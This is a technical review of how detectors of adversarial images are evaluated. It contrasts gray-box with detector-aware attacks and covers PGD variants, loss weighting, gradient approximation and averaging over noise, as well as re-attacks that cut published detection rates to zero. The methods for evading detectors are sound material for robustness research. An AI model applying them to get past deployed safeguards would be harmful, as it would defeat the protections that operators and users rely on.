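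Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of the gap between the results for the two losses. At a budget of 0.1 and an FPR of 10%, 8.5% of the cross-entropy attacks got past the detector, compared with 32% of the margin-loss attacks. They write that results for the two losses usually differ by at most a few percentage points.

Tramèr and colleagues inspected the published code and found that its L∞ PGD didn't take the sign of the gradient, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. With cross-entropy loss, they put the gradient's size at up to 1 when the classifier can hardly decide between two classes, and at 0.00001 or less when it is confident. The size of the margin loss's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. An unsigned cross-entropy attack can therefore stall soon after it fools the classifier, while a margin-loss attack keeps moving.

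Yu and colleagues took their steps with Adam, which adjusts for the size of recent gradients but doesn't remove the problem. At Adam's usual settings, large gradients keep shrinking its steps long after they occur. After ten steps with a gradient of 1 and forty with a gradient near zero, its next step is only about 2% of full size, whereas a signed step would still be full size.

Yu and colleagues told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left out the sign on purpose. As the name "PGD" covers several algorithms, this wasn't necessarily a mistake, but it changes what the table measures. The 97.6% and 89.6% are detection rates for an unusual version of PGD, and they don't show how the detector would do against the standard one. The same unsigned PGD also runs inside the detector, where it counts the steps to the nearest boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think that the detector would probably have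 worked better with signed steps, because the number of steps would then have been a better measure of distance. (They also evaded the detector completely with an attack designed for it.)

Abusnaina and colleagues retested the detector with PGD from a public attack library, whose L∞ version uses signed steps. They report an AUC of 86.0% on ImageNet and 58.6% on CIFAR-10. An AUC isn't a detection rate, but the two can still be compared. Detection never falls as the FPR rises, so a detector that catches 97.6% of attacks at 5% FPR must have an AUC of at least

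$$0.95 \times 0.976 = 92.7\%.$$

The ImageNet result is below that minimum, even though the budget was smaller (0.02 instead of 0.03). The retest therefore contradicts the claim that the original figure holds for PGD in general.

It doesn't show that the sign is the reason. Abusnaina and colleagues also used a different classifier and untargeted attacks, and failed attacks in the test set would lower the AUC as well. The poor result on CIFAR-10 is less surprising, because Yu and colleagues had warned that both of their assumptions fail on that dataset and advised against using the detector there. Their classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise on CIFAR-10.

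### A larger budget can make detection easier or harder

A larger budget helped the attacker against Yu and colleagues' detector, but Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison of eight detectors shows that the effect depends on the detector. The relevant results are in their "white box" tables, since they use "gray box" for attacks made on a substitute classifier.

These are the results for six of the detectors against untargeted L∞ PGD on CIFAR-10, with the FPR in brackets. NSS and SFAD are new here. NSS looks for unnatural statistics in the pixels, and SFAD uses the confidence of extra classifiers attached to the network's last layers.

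| Detector | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and dropout uncertainty | 92.3% (1.0%) | 99.9% (0.0%) |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | 94.4% (1.8%) | 99.2% (0.3%) |
| NSS | 57.1% (6.6%) | 93.2% (6.6%) |
| SFAD | 29.5% (10.9%) | 52.9% (10.9%) |
| MagNet | 0.6% (0.8%) | 0.7% (0.8%) |
| Feature Squeezing | 8.2% (5.1%) | 0.2% (5.1%) |

Doubling the budget makes PGD easier for four of these detectors to catch, but much harder for Feature Squeezing. At 16/255, Feature Squeezing rejects clean images about 25 times as often as adversarial ones, because smoothing hardly changes the output for an image that lies deep inside the wrong class. MagNet rejects attacked images about as often as clean ones at both budgets, so its score is almost useless for telling them apart here.

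Whether the detection rate rises or falls can also depend on the dataset. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the same increase in budget lowered SFAD's detection rate from 24.1% to 14.0% and raised MagNet's from 65.7% to 93.0%.

The larger budget barely affected the classifier's accuracy, which PGD had already reduced from 89.1% to 0.8% at 8/255 and which was 0.3% at 16/255. But NSS detects 57% of the adversarial examples at 8/255 and 93% at 16/255, a difference that an evaluator who looked only at attack success would miss.

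Every image an attacker can use with a budget of 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a larger budget can't make the attacker's best option worse. Detection rates are higher at 16/255 because PGD uses the extra budget even when that makes the image easier to detect. To support a claim about budgets up to 16/255, an evaluator should also test several smaller budgets and report the lowest detection rate.

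Small budgets can reverse the ranking of detectors. With an L2 budget of 0.25, PGD still reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 14%. Feature Squeezing detected 73.6% of those attacks at an FPR of 5.1%, while LID detected 30.5% at an FPR of 16.8%. At 8/255 in L∞, LID detected 94.4% and Feature Squeezing 8.2%. Aldahdooh and colleagues average each detector's results over all their attacks. Feature Squeezing's average of 43.9% on CIFAR-10 covers 18 attack settings with detection rates from 0.2% to 78.2%, so adding a few more small-budget attacks would have raised it.

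The comparison has two weaknesses. The detectors' false-positive rates range from under 1% to almost 25%, which makes some rows hard to compare. Aldahdooh and colleagues also retrained the LID and kernel-density detectors for each attack, so these detectors' high detection rates were measured on the same attack and perturbation budget they were trained on.

### Attacks that the detector has not seen

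Before testing a detector against a gray-box attacker, who doesn't adapt to the detector, the evaluator may have tuned the detector to the attack. To measure how much this tuning helps the detector, Abusnaina and colleagues trained detectors on Carlini and Wagner's attack and tested them on other attacks. Their own detector links an image to its nearest neighbours among clean and adversarial reference images, and a neural network classifies the graph.

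| Detector and dataset | AUC on PGD, trained on PGD | AUC on PGD, trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour graph, ImageNet | 98.4% | 89.6% |
| Neighbour graph, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 63.1% |
| LID, ImageNet | 98.1% | 52.5% |
| LID, CIFAR-10 | 68.0% | 61.3% |

Abusnaina and colleagues conclude that training on a strong attack lets their detector recognise other attacks. The ImageNet result supports this for PGD, but an AUC of 63.1% on CIFAR-10 is not much better than guessing.

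Detection rates can also change when the attack images are made on a different classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues built a substitute CIFAR-10 classifier that differed from the original only by one added dropout layer, and ran PGD on it. At 8/255, LID detected 94.4% of the images made on the original classifier but only 2.8% of those made on the substitute. The kernel-density detector's rate fell from 92.3% to 1.9%, while the rate for Feature Squeezing, which never trains on attacks, rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. An attacker who knows less about the classifier could therefore be much harder for some detectors to catch. This is a reason to add attacks from a substitute classifier to the test, again counting only images that fool the real classifier.

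SAEgis has the same problem when it reads only one late layer. Across the three datasets in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, that version detected 28% to 58% of the images from two recent attacks when its features came from an older attack. A version that reads the first layer of the vision encoder detected 83% to 98%, and averaging three layers gave 90% to 99%. In the late-layer case examined most closely, the scores of clean and attacked images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

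The strong result for the three-layer version needs some qualification because the experiments that selected its layers used FOA-Attack, one of the two "unseen" attacks in the later test. The other, M-Attack, is very similar and activates almost the same features in the first vision layer. All of these attacks were made on other models and transferred, so they don't show how well SAEgis would detect PGD attacks that use the model's own gradients. A cleaner test would hold one attack out of all design decisions, including the choice of layers.

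### Falcon and commercial image services

An outside company that runs a detector may see only the labels and confidence scores that a service returns. Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed Falcon for this situation in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*. Like several earlier detectors, Falcon adds noise and monitors the output, but it adapts the noise to each image.

Falcon first passes the image through a network that compresses and reconstructs it. The difference between the image and its reconstruction, which consists mostly of fine detail, becomes the noise pattern. A second network chooses how strongly to add it. Both networks train on clean images only. Falcon then compares the service's outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ before and after adding the noise:

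$$\text{score} = \mathrm{Flag}(y_1, y_2) + 1 - \cos(y_1, y_2),$$

where Flag is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise, and cos is the cosine similarity of the confidence scores. If the label stays the same and the similarity is 0.98, the score is 0.02. If the label changes and the similarity falls to 0.3, it is 1.7.

The two parts work better against different attacks. Against PGD, the label change alone had an AUC of 85%, and the cosine part had 100%. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the label change had 94% and the cosine part 89%. This fits the earlier finding that PGD pushes images deep into the wrong class, where noise may lower the network's confidence without changing the label.

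At a false-positive rate of 5%, Falcon detected 92.5% to 99.0% of untargeted PGD examples on four datasets. Across ten attacks on each dataset, its lowest detection rate was 85.3%, for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. When Shen and colleagues trained Falcon on images from only ten of the classifier's 1,000 ImageNet classes, its detection rate for PGD fell from 93.1% to 82.3%.

Shen and colleagues then tested Falcon on image services from Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google. It detected 78% to 96% of the attacks, depending on the service and the attack. They summarise this as about 80%, which is close to the worst result; the mean is 87%.

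Shen and colleagues used four attacks that work without access to the model's internals. They did not use PGD, because the services don't expose their gradients. This attacker therefore knew less than a gray-box attacker does. Each test also used only 100 clean images. A detection rate of 78 out of 100 has a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 86%, and five false positives out of 100 are compatible with a true FPR between about 2% and 11%.

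Shen and colleagues describe a constant threshold of 0.5 but report an FPR of exactly 5.00% for Falcon on all four datasets and all six services. A constant threshold is unlikely to produce the same rate every time. They probably adjusted the threshold until 5% of the clean test images were above it, so an operator's FPR could be noticeably different.

Their results for Feature Squeezing show how little can be carried over from one paper to another. Shen and colleagues and Aldahdooh and colleagues both tested it on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of about 5%:

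| | PGD | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | 8.2% (L∞, ε = 8/255) | 56.2% (L∞ version) |
| Shen and colleagues | 46.0% | 5.6% |

The two papers differ even on which attack is harder to detect. They used different classifiers and may have set up the attacks and squeezers differently, so both results could be correct. The safest way to compare a new detector with an old one is to run both on the same attacked images, as both papers did.

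### What a gray-box detection rate is worth

This test is useful because many attackers won't have adapted to the detector. They may download attack code, run it on a model they have and send the images without suspecting a detector. A gray-box detection rate estimates what fraction of those images a system would catch, provided that the attacks in the test resemble the ones it receives. Evaluators can also compare detectors with little work, because they can use one set of attacked images for all of them.

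The history of the field is a reason not to rely on gray-box results. Tramèr and colleagues describe how researchers often tested a defence only against fixed, fairly weak attacks, and others soon got around it with a stronger one. By their count, the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. A paper that reports only gray-box results today is therefore well below the usual standard.

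The two positions are compatible because they concern different claims. A detector-aware attacker can always use the gray-box attack if nothing better turns up, so under the same budget and threshold, the gray-box detection rate is an upper limit on the detection rate against that attacker's best attack. A low gray-box rate is therefore enough to reject a detector, but a high one doesn't show how far detection would fall against a detector-aware attack. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Falcon's detection of PGD fell from 93.1% to 60.5% when Shen and colleagues made the attack account for the detector.

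It is also unclear how long an attacker would remain unaware of the detector. Shen and colleagues describe a system that replies "invalid input" when it rejects an image. An attacker who gets a label for a clean photograph and then this message for the attacked version has good reason to suspect a detector.

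## Measuring detection when the attacker targets the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. A detector-aware test searches for such images within the perturbation budget. If the search fails, either no such image exists or the search was too weak to find one. Flaws in the search therefore tend to make the detector look better than it is, and some published detection rates fell to zero when other researchers searched again.

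### Two goals in one loss

The usual approach adds the two goals together. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{x'} \; L(f, x', t) + \lambda\, g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss for the target label $t$, and $g$ is the detector's score, shifted so that the detector accepts an image when $g$ is below zero. The weight λ sets how much the detector's term counts relative to the classifier's loss. PGD then runs as before, but on the gradient of the sum.

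Attackers can clip an image to keep it inside the budget, but they have no easy way to move a rejected image to the nearest one the detector accepts, so they need the weight.

Suppose a search could end at one of three images:

| Image | $L$ | $g$ | Outcome | Sum at λ = 0.25 | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | +0.5 | wrong label, rejected | 0.225 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
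| B | 2.0 | −1.5 | right label, accepted | 1.625 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | wrong label, accepted | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Only C is a successful attack, but A has the lowest sum when λ = 0.25, and B has the lowest when λ = 2. The attack finds C only if λ is between 0.5 and about 1.14. If C's loss were 0.7 instead of 0.4, no λ would give C the lowest sum, because C would need a λ above 1 to have a lower sum than A and a λ below 0.93 to have a lower sum than B.

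### Why the search fails

The right weight is unknown in advance and differs from image to image. Bryniarski and colleagues say it may also change during a search, so that a weight that works at the end is wrong at the start. Some evaluations don't tune the weight. For example, Zhou and colleagues attack their batch detector USAD by summing the cross-entropy of all the images and subtracting the detection score, with no weight. One part of that score is the difference between two spreads that each lie between 0 and 1, while the summed cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the cross-entropy may well dominate the search. Repeating the attack with several weights would show whether it does.

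*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers, tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The detector's robust accuracy (roughly, the share of inputs on which the attack fails) stayed between 20.7% and 23.4% at an FPR of 5%. The weight made little difference within that range, but the range covers only a factor of four, and the gradients of a classifier and a detector can differ in size by much more.

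Image B illustrates a related problem, which Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. The detector already accepts B comfortably, yet the attack has used its budget to lower the detector's score further while the classifier still labels B correctly. The researchers avoid this by attacking only the classifier while the label is correct, and only the detector once the label is wrong.

The two goals often conflict, so a second version of the attack also removes the part of each step that would undo earlier progress. Suppose that moving in the direction (1, 0) changes the label fastest and moving in the direction (−0.8, 0.6) lowers the detector's score fastest. A step in the first direction then raises the score by 80% of the amount that a step of the same length in the second would lower it. Removing the conflicting part leaves (0.36, 0.48), which makes 36% as much progress on the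 label and, for small steps, barely changes the detector's score.

An attack can fail even with a perfect search if improving its loss doesn't always bring it closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues describe a system that has one detector per class and outputs the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. But an attack can do that by raising every score equally, including that of the true class, which leaves the label unchanged.

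Other searches fail because the gradient is useless. If a detector rounds or counts something, a tiny change to the image usually leaves its score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Evaluators often use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real detector forwards but substitutes a smooth function for that step when computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this works only for steps that are almost smooth already. Gradients can also become unusable by accident. One defence they examined passed its outputs through an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel mathematically but make the computed gradients unstable.

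An attack that needs no gradients is a useful check if it targets both the classifier and the detector. *A Few Large Shifts* includes one, but it uses only the classifier's output, so it can't reveal a problem with the detector's gradients. Attacking a similar model and transferring the images is an even weaker check. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robustness or less.

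Detectors that add random noise are also harder to evaluate, because the gradient changes with every draw. The standard solution, Expectation over Transformation, is to average the gradient over many draws at each step of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on ME-Net, a defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Without averaging, their attack left the classifier with 35% accuracy, in line with the original paper. Averaging over 40 draws cut this to 15%. The original evaluation had restarted its attack several times, but restarts are a poor substitute for averaging when every step follows a noisy gradient.

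Randomness also makes it useful for an attacker to submit the same image repeatedly. If a detector accepts a particular adversarial image 10% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. An evaluation of a randomized detector should therefore state how many tries the attacker gets.

Whatever approximations the search uses, the evaluator should run the final image through the real classifier and the real detector at the frozen threshold, with fresh random draws. No standard program can carry out the whole evaluation. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks on classifiers, can't be applied directly to many detectors. Tramèr and colleagues argue that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand, because for any fixed attack someone could build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

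### The same detectors, attacked again

Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen defences whose designers had nearly all run adaptive attacks of their own. They lowered the reported robustness of every one. Three of the thirteen were detectors of the kinds discussed here:

| Detector and dataset | What the figure measures | Designers' figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues' noise test, CIFAR-10 | detection rate | 71.4% | 0% |
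| Yu and colleagues' noise and step tests, ImageNet | detection rate at 20% FPR | 49% | 0% |
| The same tests, CIFAR-10 | detection rate at 20% FPR | 37.4% | 0% |
| Yin and colleagues' detectors with a separate classifier, CIFAR-10 | robust accuracy at 5% FPR | 30% | 11% |
| Yin and colleagues' detectors used as the classifier, CIFAR-10 | robust accuracy at 5% FPR | 55% | 37% |

Roth and colleagues' score can rise because noise easily changes the network's output or because the network is unusually confident in its label. Their detector-aware attack addressed the first cause by averaging over noise, but it kept PGD's ordinary loss, which raises confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for outputs typical of clean images. Without averaging, the test detected 17% of their attacks, and a version with ten sources of noise detected 10%. When they added averaging, the test detected none,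 though it still rejected some clean images.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, reached almost the same result independently. They set the FPR to 5% and attacked the test at four noise levels, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1:

| Noise level | Attack ignores the detector | Attack averages over noise | Attack imitates clean outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
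| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The middle attack does target the detector, so a paper that reported 88.2% could accurately describe its evaluation as adaptive. Detection also depends on the false-positive rate (FPR) allowed. At a noise level of 0.1, the detector catches the same attack 48.8% of the time at an FPR of 5% but only 3.6% of the time at 1%.

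Yu and colleagues reported a worst-case detection rate of 49% on ImageNet, at an L∞ budget of 0.1. Their attack's objective was the sum of four terms, one for the wrong label, which had a fixed weight, and three for the detector's tests. Which test caught more images depended on the attack's step size. With cross-entropy loss and small steps, the noise test caught 58.5% of the images and the search for a chosen class caught 20.5%. With steps ten times as large, the figures were 6.6% and 72.4%. They concluded that the tests conflict, so an attacker who passes one tends to fail the other.

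Tramèr and colleagues suspected that a sum of four terms was too hard to optimise. They replaced it with a simpler search and found images that passed every test. On ImageNet the classifier's accuracy fell below 1% with no detections, and on CIFAR-10 it fell to 0%. The conflict was real for the original search, but it was not a property of the images. Yu and colleagues had also noted that their attack converged within 50 steps. A loss that has levelled off means that this search has little more to find, but a different search might do better.

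Yin and colleagues' 2020 system resisted attack better. It trains one detector for each class on attacked images and comes in two versions. In the first, an ordinary classifier picks the label, and only that class's detector decides whether to reject the image. The designers attacked this version by raising the highest detector score among all the wrong classes, so they often altered the image to fool a detector that didn't affect the decision. The second version uses the detectors as the classifier. The designers attacked it with the loss described above, which can improve without changing the label.

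Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to withstand attack. They targeted each wrong label in turn and kept the most successful attack, which reduced robust accuracy to 11% and 37%. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. The system is also simple, with no obvious source of broken gradients, so they think a much stronger attack is unlikely. Still, 37% is below the robust accuracy a classifier gets from ordinary adversarial training, which means training on attacked images with their correct labels.

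Bryniarski and colleagues tested four more detectors. Their measure, SR@5, is the share of targeted attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the detector when its FPR is 5%:

| Detector | What it looks for | Success reported earlier, ε = 0.01 | SR@5, ε = 0.01 | SR@5, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | traces of weaknesses planted in the classifier | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | activation patterns typical of attacks | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
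| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | disagreement between two classifiers | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis (SPAM) | unusual relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

At the larger budget, about 8/255, between 62% and 98% of attacks succeeded even when the detectors rejected half of all clean images. The designers of the first two detectors confirmed that the attack images evaded detection. The result for the fourth is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network.

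The results for Dense Layer Analysis also depend heavily on the choice of attack. At the smaller budget, the version of the attack that works on one goal at a time succeeded 83% of the time. The version that also removes conflicting parts of each step succeeded only 37% of the time, although it did as well or better on the other detectors. An evaluator who ran only the second version would have greatly overestimated how well the detector resists attack.

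### Training a detector on attacks against itself

Detectors might resist attacks aimed at them if they were trained on such attacks. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with a small neural network that takes the classifier's outputs with and without noise as input. They attacked it, retrained it on the new adversarial examples and repeated this 25 times. The final detector caught 83.1% of the attacks that imitate clean outputs but only 2.9% of those optimised against the detector itself. They conclude that output statistics can't be used to detect adversarial examples. But the experiment only shows that retraining failed to protect one small network, which is too little evidence for such a general conclusion.

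In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained 18 detectors, using six network architectures on each of three datasets. All 18 had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD, but 16 had an AUC of 0.05 or less under Bryniarski and colleagues' two attacks. After they retrained the detectors on detector-aware attacks with a budget of 16/255, none had an SR@5 above 6% at that budget.

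Lapid and colleagues' results at smaller budgets give a reason to doubt the near-zero figures at 16/255. The attacks generally succeeded more often as the budget shrank, with an SR@5 of up to 17%. A larger budget can't make the attacker's best option worse, so the near-zero figures partly reflect a search that worked less well at the larger budget. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attack's loss levelled off at a much higher value after retraining, and they take this as a sign of robustness. However, gradients that no longer guide the attack effectively could produce the same curve.

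A study from November 2026 gives a more modest result and more detail about its limits. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its predictions. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. For each input, the detector's score is

$$A(x) = 1 - \pi_{\phi}\bigl(\hat{y}(x) \mid x\bigr),$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the classifier's label and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the verifier gives to that label. If the classifier labels an attacked cat "ship" and the verifier gives "ship" a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.6 for ships, the detector rejects the image. To get past it, the attacker has to push the verifier's probability for "ship" above 40% as well.

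Each predicted class has its own threshold, the 95th percentile of the scores of clean images that the classifier assigns to that class. A single threshold could reject many clean cats and hardly any ships if the verifier's confidence were lower on cats. However, separate thresholds are each based on fewer images. Calibration uses 15% of the training data, which is roughly 750 images per class on CIFAR-10 and about 75 on STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 labelled training images. On STL-10, the highest four or so scores therefore determine each threshold. Classes with fewer than 20 calibration images use a common threshold.

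Training uses a seven-step PGD attack to search for images that the classifier gives a chosen wrong label and for which the verifier fails to recover the true label. The attack also pushes the classifier's activations towards those of genuine images of the wrong class, using "activation signatures", sets of up to 256 activations per class that best separate genuine members from adversarial imitations. The verifier then learns to recover the true label of these images while staying close to the classifier's predictions on clean ones. The signatures are used only in training, so checking an image takes one pass through each network.

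Vashagh and Razavi-Far repeated the main experiments with three random seeds on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. For each test they kept 1,000 successful targeted attacks, 100 for each target class, on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and they checked that every image was inside its budget. The measured FPR was between 5.1% and 5.6%. They also attacked four simpler detectors, each with an attack aimed at its own score. The detection rates at 5% FPR, averaged over the seeds, were:

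| Dataset | Verifier, L∞ PGD (8/255) | Verifier, L2 attack (3.0) | Best simpler detector, L∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 62.0% | 0.2% |

Among the simpler detectors on CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 0.0% for a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features, 0.6% for an energy score computed from all the logits, 0.5% for the classifier's highest probability and 0.0% for a logistic regression on activations. Rejecting 5% of images at random would have detected more adversarial examples than any of these detectors did.

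The verifier's 38.8% is the mean of three seeds with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 25% to 53%. The paper also reports that 57.2% of the attacks got past the deployed detector, which implies a detection rate of 42.8%. The two detection rates probably differ because the class thresholds reject slightly more than 5% of clean images, while the 38.8% is for an FPR of exactly 5%.

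The L2 results vary widely between datasets, partly because the same budget allows larger changes per value in smaller images. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ attacker can reach an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so an L2 budget of 3.0 allows every perturbation available to that attacker and many more. Spread evenly, the L2 budget would change each value by almost 14 levels. On STL-10, whose photographs are 96×96 pixels, it would change each value by fewer than 5. The collapse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is therefore partly the effect of a larger budget, and the better result on STL-10 may be the effect of a smaller one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far interpret the results as a limit on how well the verifier handles other kinds of perturbation. That may also be true, but this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

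Detector-aware training accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Without it, the AUC on CIFAR-10 under PGD fell from 81.7% to 1.0%, and 99.8% of the attacks got through. The signatures made detection slightly worse, lowering the verifier's AUC from 83.2% to 79.1% and raising the share of attacks that passed it from 51.1% to 57.2%. They did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images, mainly on CIFAR-10.

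Two other L∞ attacks, not used in training, gave almost the same detection rates as PGD on all three datasets, which is some evidence that PGD had found most of the adversarial examples that evade the verifier. But all three attacks used target labels fixed in advance. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine on each image and keep whichever works, as Tramèr and colleagues did with Yin and colleagues' system. The verifier's detection rate would probably be lower in that test.

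### How much to assume the attacker knows

All of these tests give the attacker full knowledge of the detector, and not everyone agrees that this is reasonable. In support of it, Hosseini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which Claude Shannon put as "The enemy knows the system." A secret design may leak, or an outsider may work it out. The operator then can't easily replace the detector, whereas a leaked cryptographic key takes minutes to change. A detection rate that holds against a fully informed attacker doesn't depend on keeping the design secret.

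The reply is that most attackers aren't fully informed, which makes their attacks less effective. *RAID* (2025) offers some evidence from a related field, the detection of AI-generated images. It attacked seven detectors one at a time and tried the resulting images on the other six. Every attack had a success rate of 7.5% or less on at least one of the others, so an attacker who guesses the wrong detector may fail. But attacks transferred well between detectors built on the same kind of network, so guessing the kind of network may be enough, and popular kinds are easy to guess.

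The other part of the reply concerns the effort an attack takes. Yu and colleagues claim only that their detector "raises the bar" for attackers. At first it did. The detector runs its own attack on every image, so Tramèr and colleagues' first search took several minutes per adversarial example. A better search then reduced the work considerably. Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes on a single GPU for their CIFAR-10 experiments and a few hours for ImageNet. Designing an attack takes more effort, in expert time, than running it, but the design work has to be done only once if the attacker publishes the code.

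Secrecy and the effort an attack takes may well protect a particular system for a while, but a benchmark test can't measure how long, because that depends on who wants to attack the system and what they would gain. An operator who relies on secrecy can still use both detection rates, one for attackers who don't know about the detector and one for when they find out. Many papers report only the first. Lapid and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers still mostly tested detectors against attackers who knew nothing about them. Newer work such as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's *GraphRectify*, however, uses detector-aware attacks for its final evaluation.

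## Counting detections, false alarms and errors in one accuracy figure

Gray-box and detector-aware detection rates both describe only the attacks that fool the classifier. Robust accuracy, the usual measure for a classifier without a detector, is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. A detection rate can't be compared with robust accuracy because it leaves out the clean images that the classifier mislabels or the detector rejects, and the attacks that the classifier withstands without the detector.

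Suppose two systems each label 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and reject none of them. In the first, an attack fools the classifier on all 900, and the detector catches half. In the second, the attack fools the classifier on 100 of them, and the detector catches none. The detection rates are 50% and 0%, but the first system withstands the attack on 450 images and the second on 800.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that adversarially trained models label more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. It argues that a system should reject an image because the classifier is likely to be wrong, not merely because someone has altered it. With an adversarially trained model, a detector that flagged every altered image would discard many correct labels.

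### What counts as an error

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a measure that covers all the outcomes:

| Classifier's label | Detector | If the input is clean | If the input is perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accepts | correct | correct |
| Correct | rejects | error (false alarm) | no error |
| Wrong | accepts | error | error (missed attack) |
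| Wrong | rejects | error | no error (detected attack) |

Let $f$ be the classifier and detector together, so that $f(x)$ is either a label or the rejection symbol ⊥. Robust accuracy with detection is then

$$A_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\bigl[\, f(x) = y \;\text{ and }\; f(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \,\bigr],$$

where $d$ is the distance in the chosen norm. A system without a detector never returns ⊥, and the formula then gives ordinary robust accuracy. This puts systems with and without detectors on the same scale.

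The first condition, $f(x) = y$, adds a penalty for rejecting a clean image, which prevents a detector from scoring 100% by rejecting everything. The second condition already covers clean images that the system accepts and mislabels, because a clean image is at distance zero from itself.

The definition counts the bottom row as an error because the system hasn't given the right answer to an ordinary input. This may seem harsh, since most operators would be glad to have the detector reject a clean image that the classifier is about to mislabel.

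### A thousand images, two attackers

Take 1,000 test images, of which the classifier labels 950 correctly. The detector wrongly rejects 50 of those, which leaves 900 that the system handles correctly before any attack. The other 100 are errors whatever the attacker does, so the evaluator only needs to attack the 900:

| | Gray-box attack | Detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 900 | 900 |
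| Attack fools the classifier | 880 | 850 |
| Detector catches | 800 | 100 |
| Attack gets through | 80 | 750 |
| Detection rate | 800 / 880 = 91% | 100 / 850 = 12% |
| Robust accuracy with detection | (900 − 80) / 1,000 = 82% | (900 − 750) / 1,000 = 15% |

The gray-box attack fails to fool the classifier on 20 images, and the detector-aware attack fails on 50. These images count as successes for the system whether or not the detector rejects them.

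Against the gray-box attack, robust accuracy is lower than the detection rate because of the 100 errors on clean images. Against the detector-aware attack, it is slightly higher because the classifier labels some adversarial images correctly even when the detector misses them. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which has no detector, kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, so a system at 15% under a similar budget would be much worse than using that model alone.

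Both figures in the example are upper limits on the true value, because the definition covers every allowed perturbation and an attack finds only some of them.

### A lower bound from published rates

Many papers report a detection rate, an FPR and the classifier's clean accuracy, but not how the errors overlap. Tramèr uses these three figures to calculate a lower bound. An image counts against the system if the classifier mislabels it when clean, if the detector rejects it when clean, or if an attack on it gets through. The share of images with at least one of these problems can't exceed the sum of the three shares. The third share is at most the false-negative rate (FNR), the fraction of successful attacks that the detector misses. Therefore

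$$A_\varepsilon(f) \ge 1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{clean error}).$$

If the detector accepts all 50 clean images that the classifier mislabels, the FPR in the example is 50 / 1,000 = 5%. The clean error is also 5%. The gray-box attack has an FNR of 80 / 880 = 9.1%, so the bound is 80.9%, close to the actual 82%. For the detector-aware attack, the FNR is 750 / 850 = 88.2% and the bound is 1.8%, far below the actual 15%.

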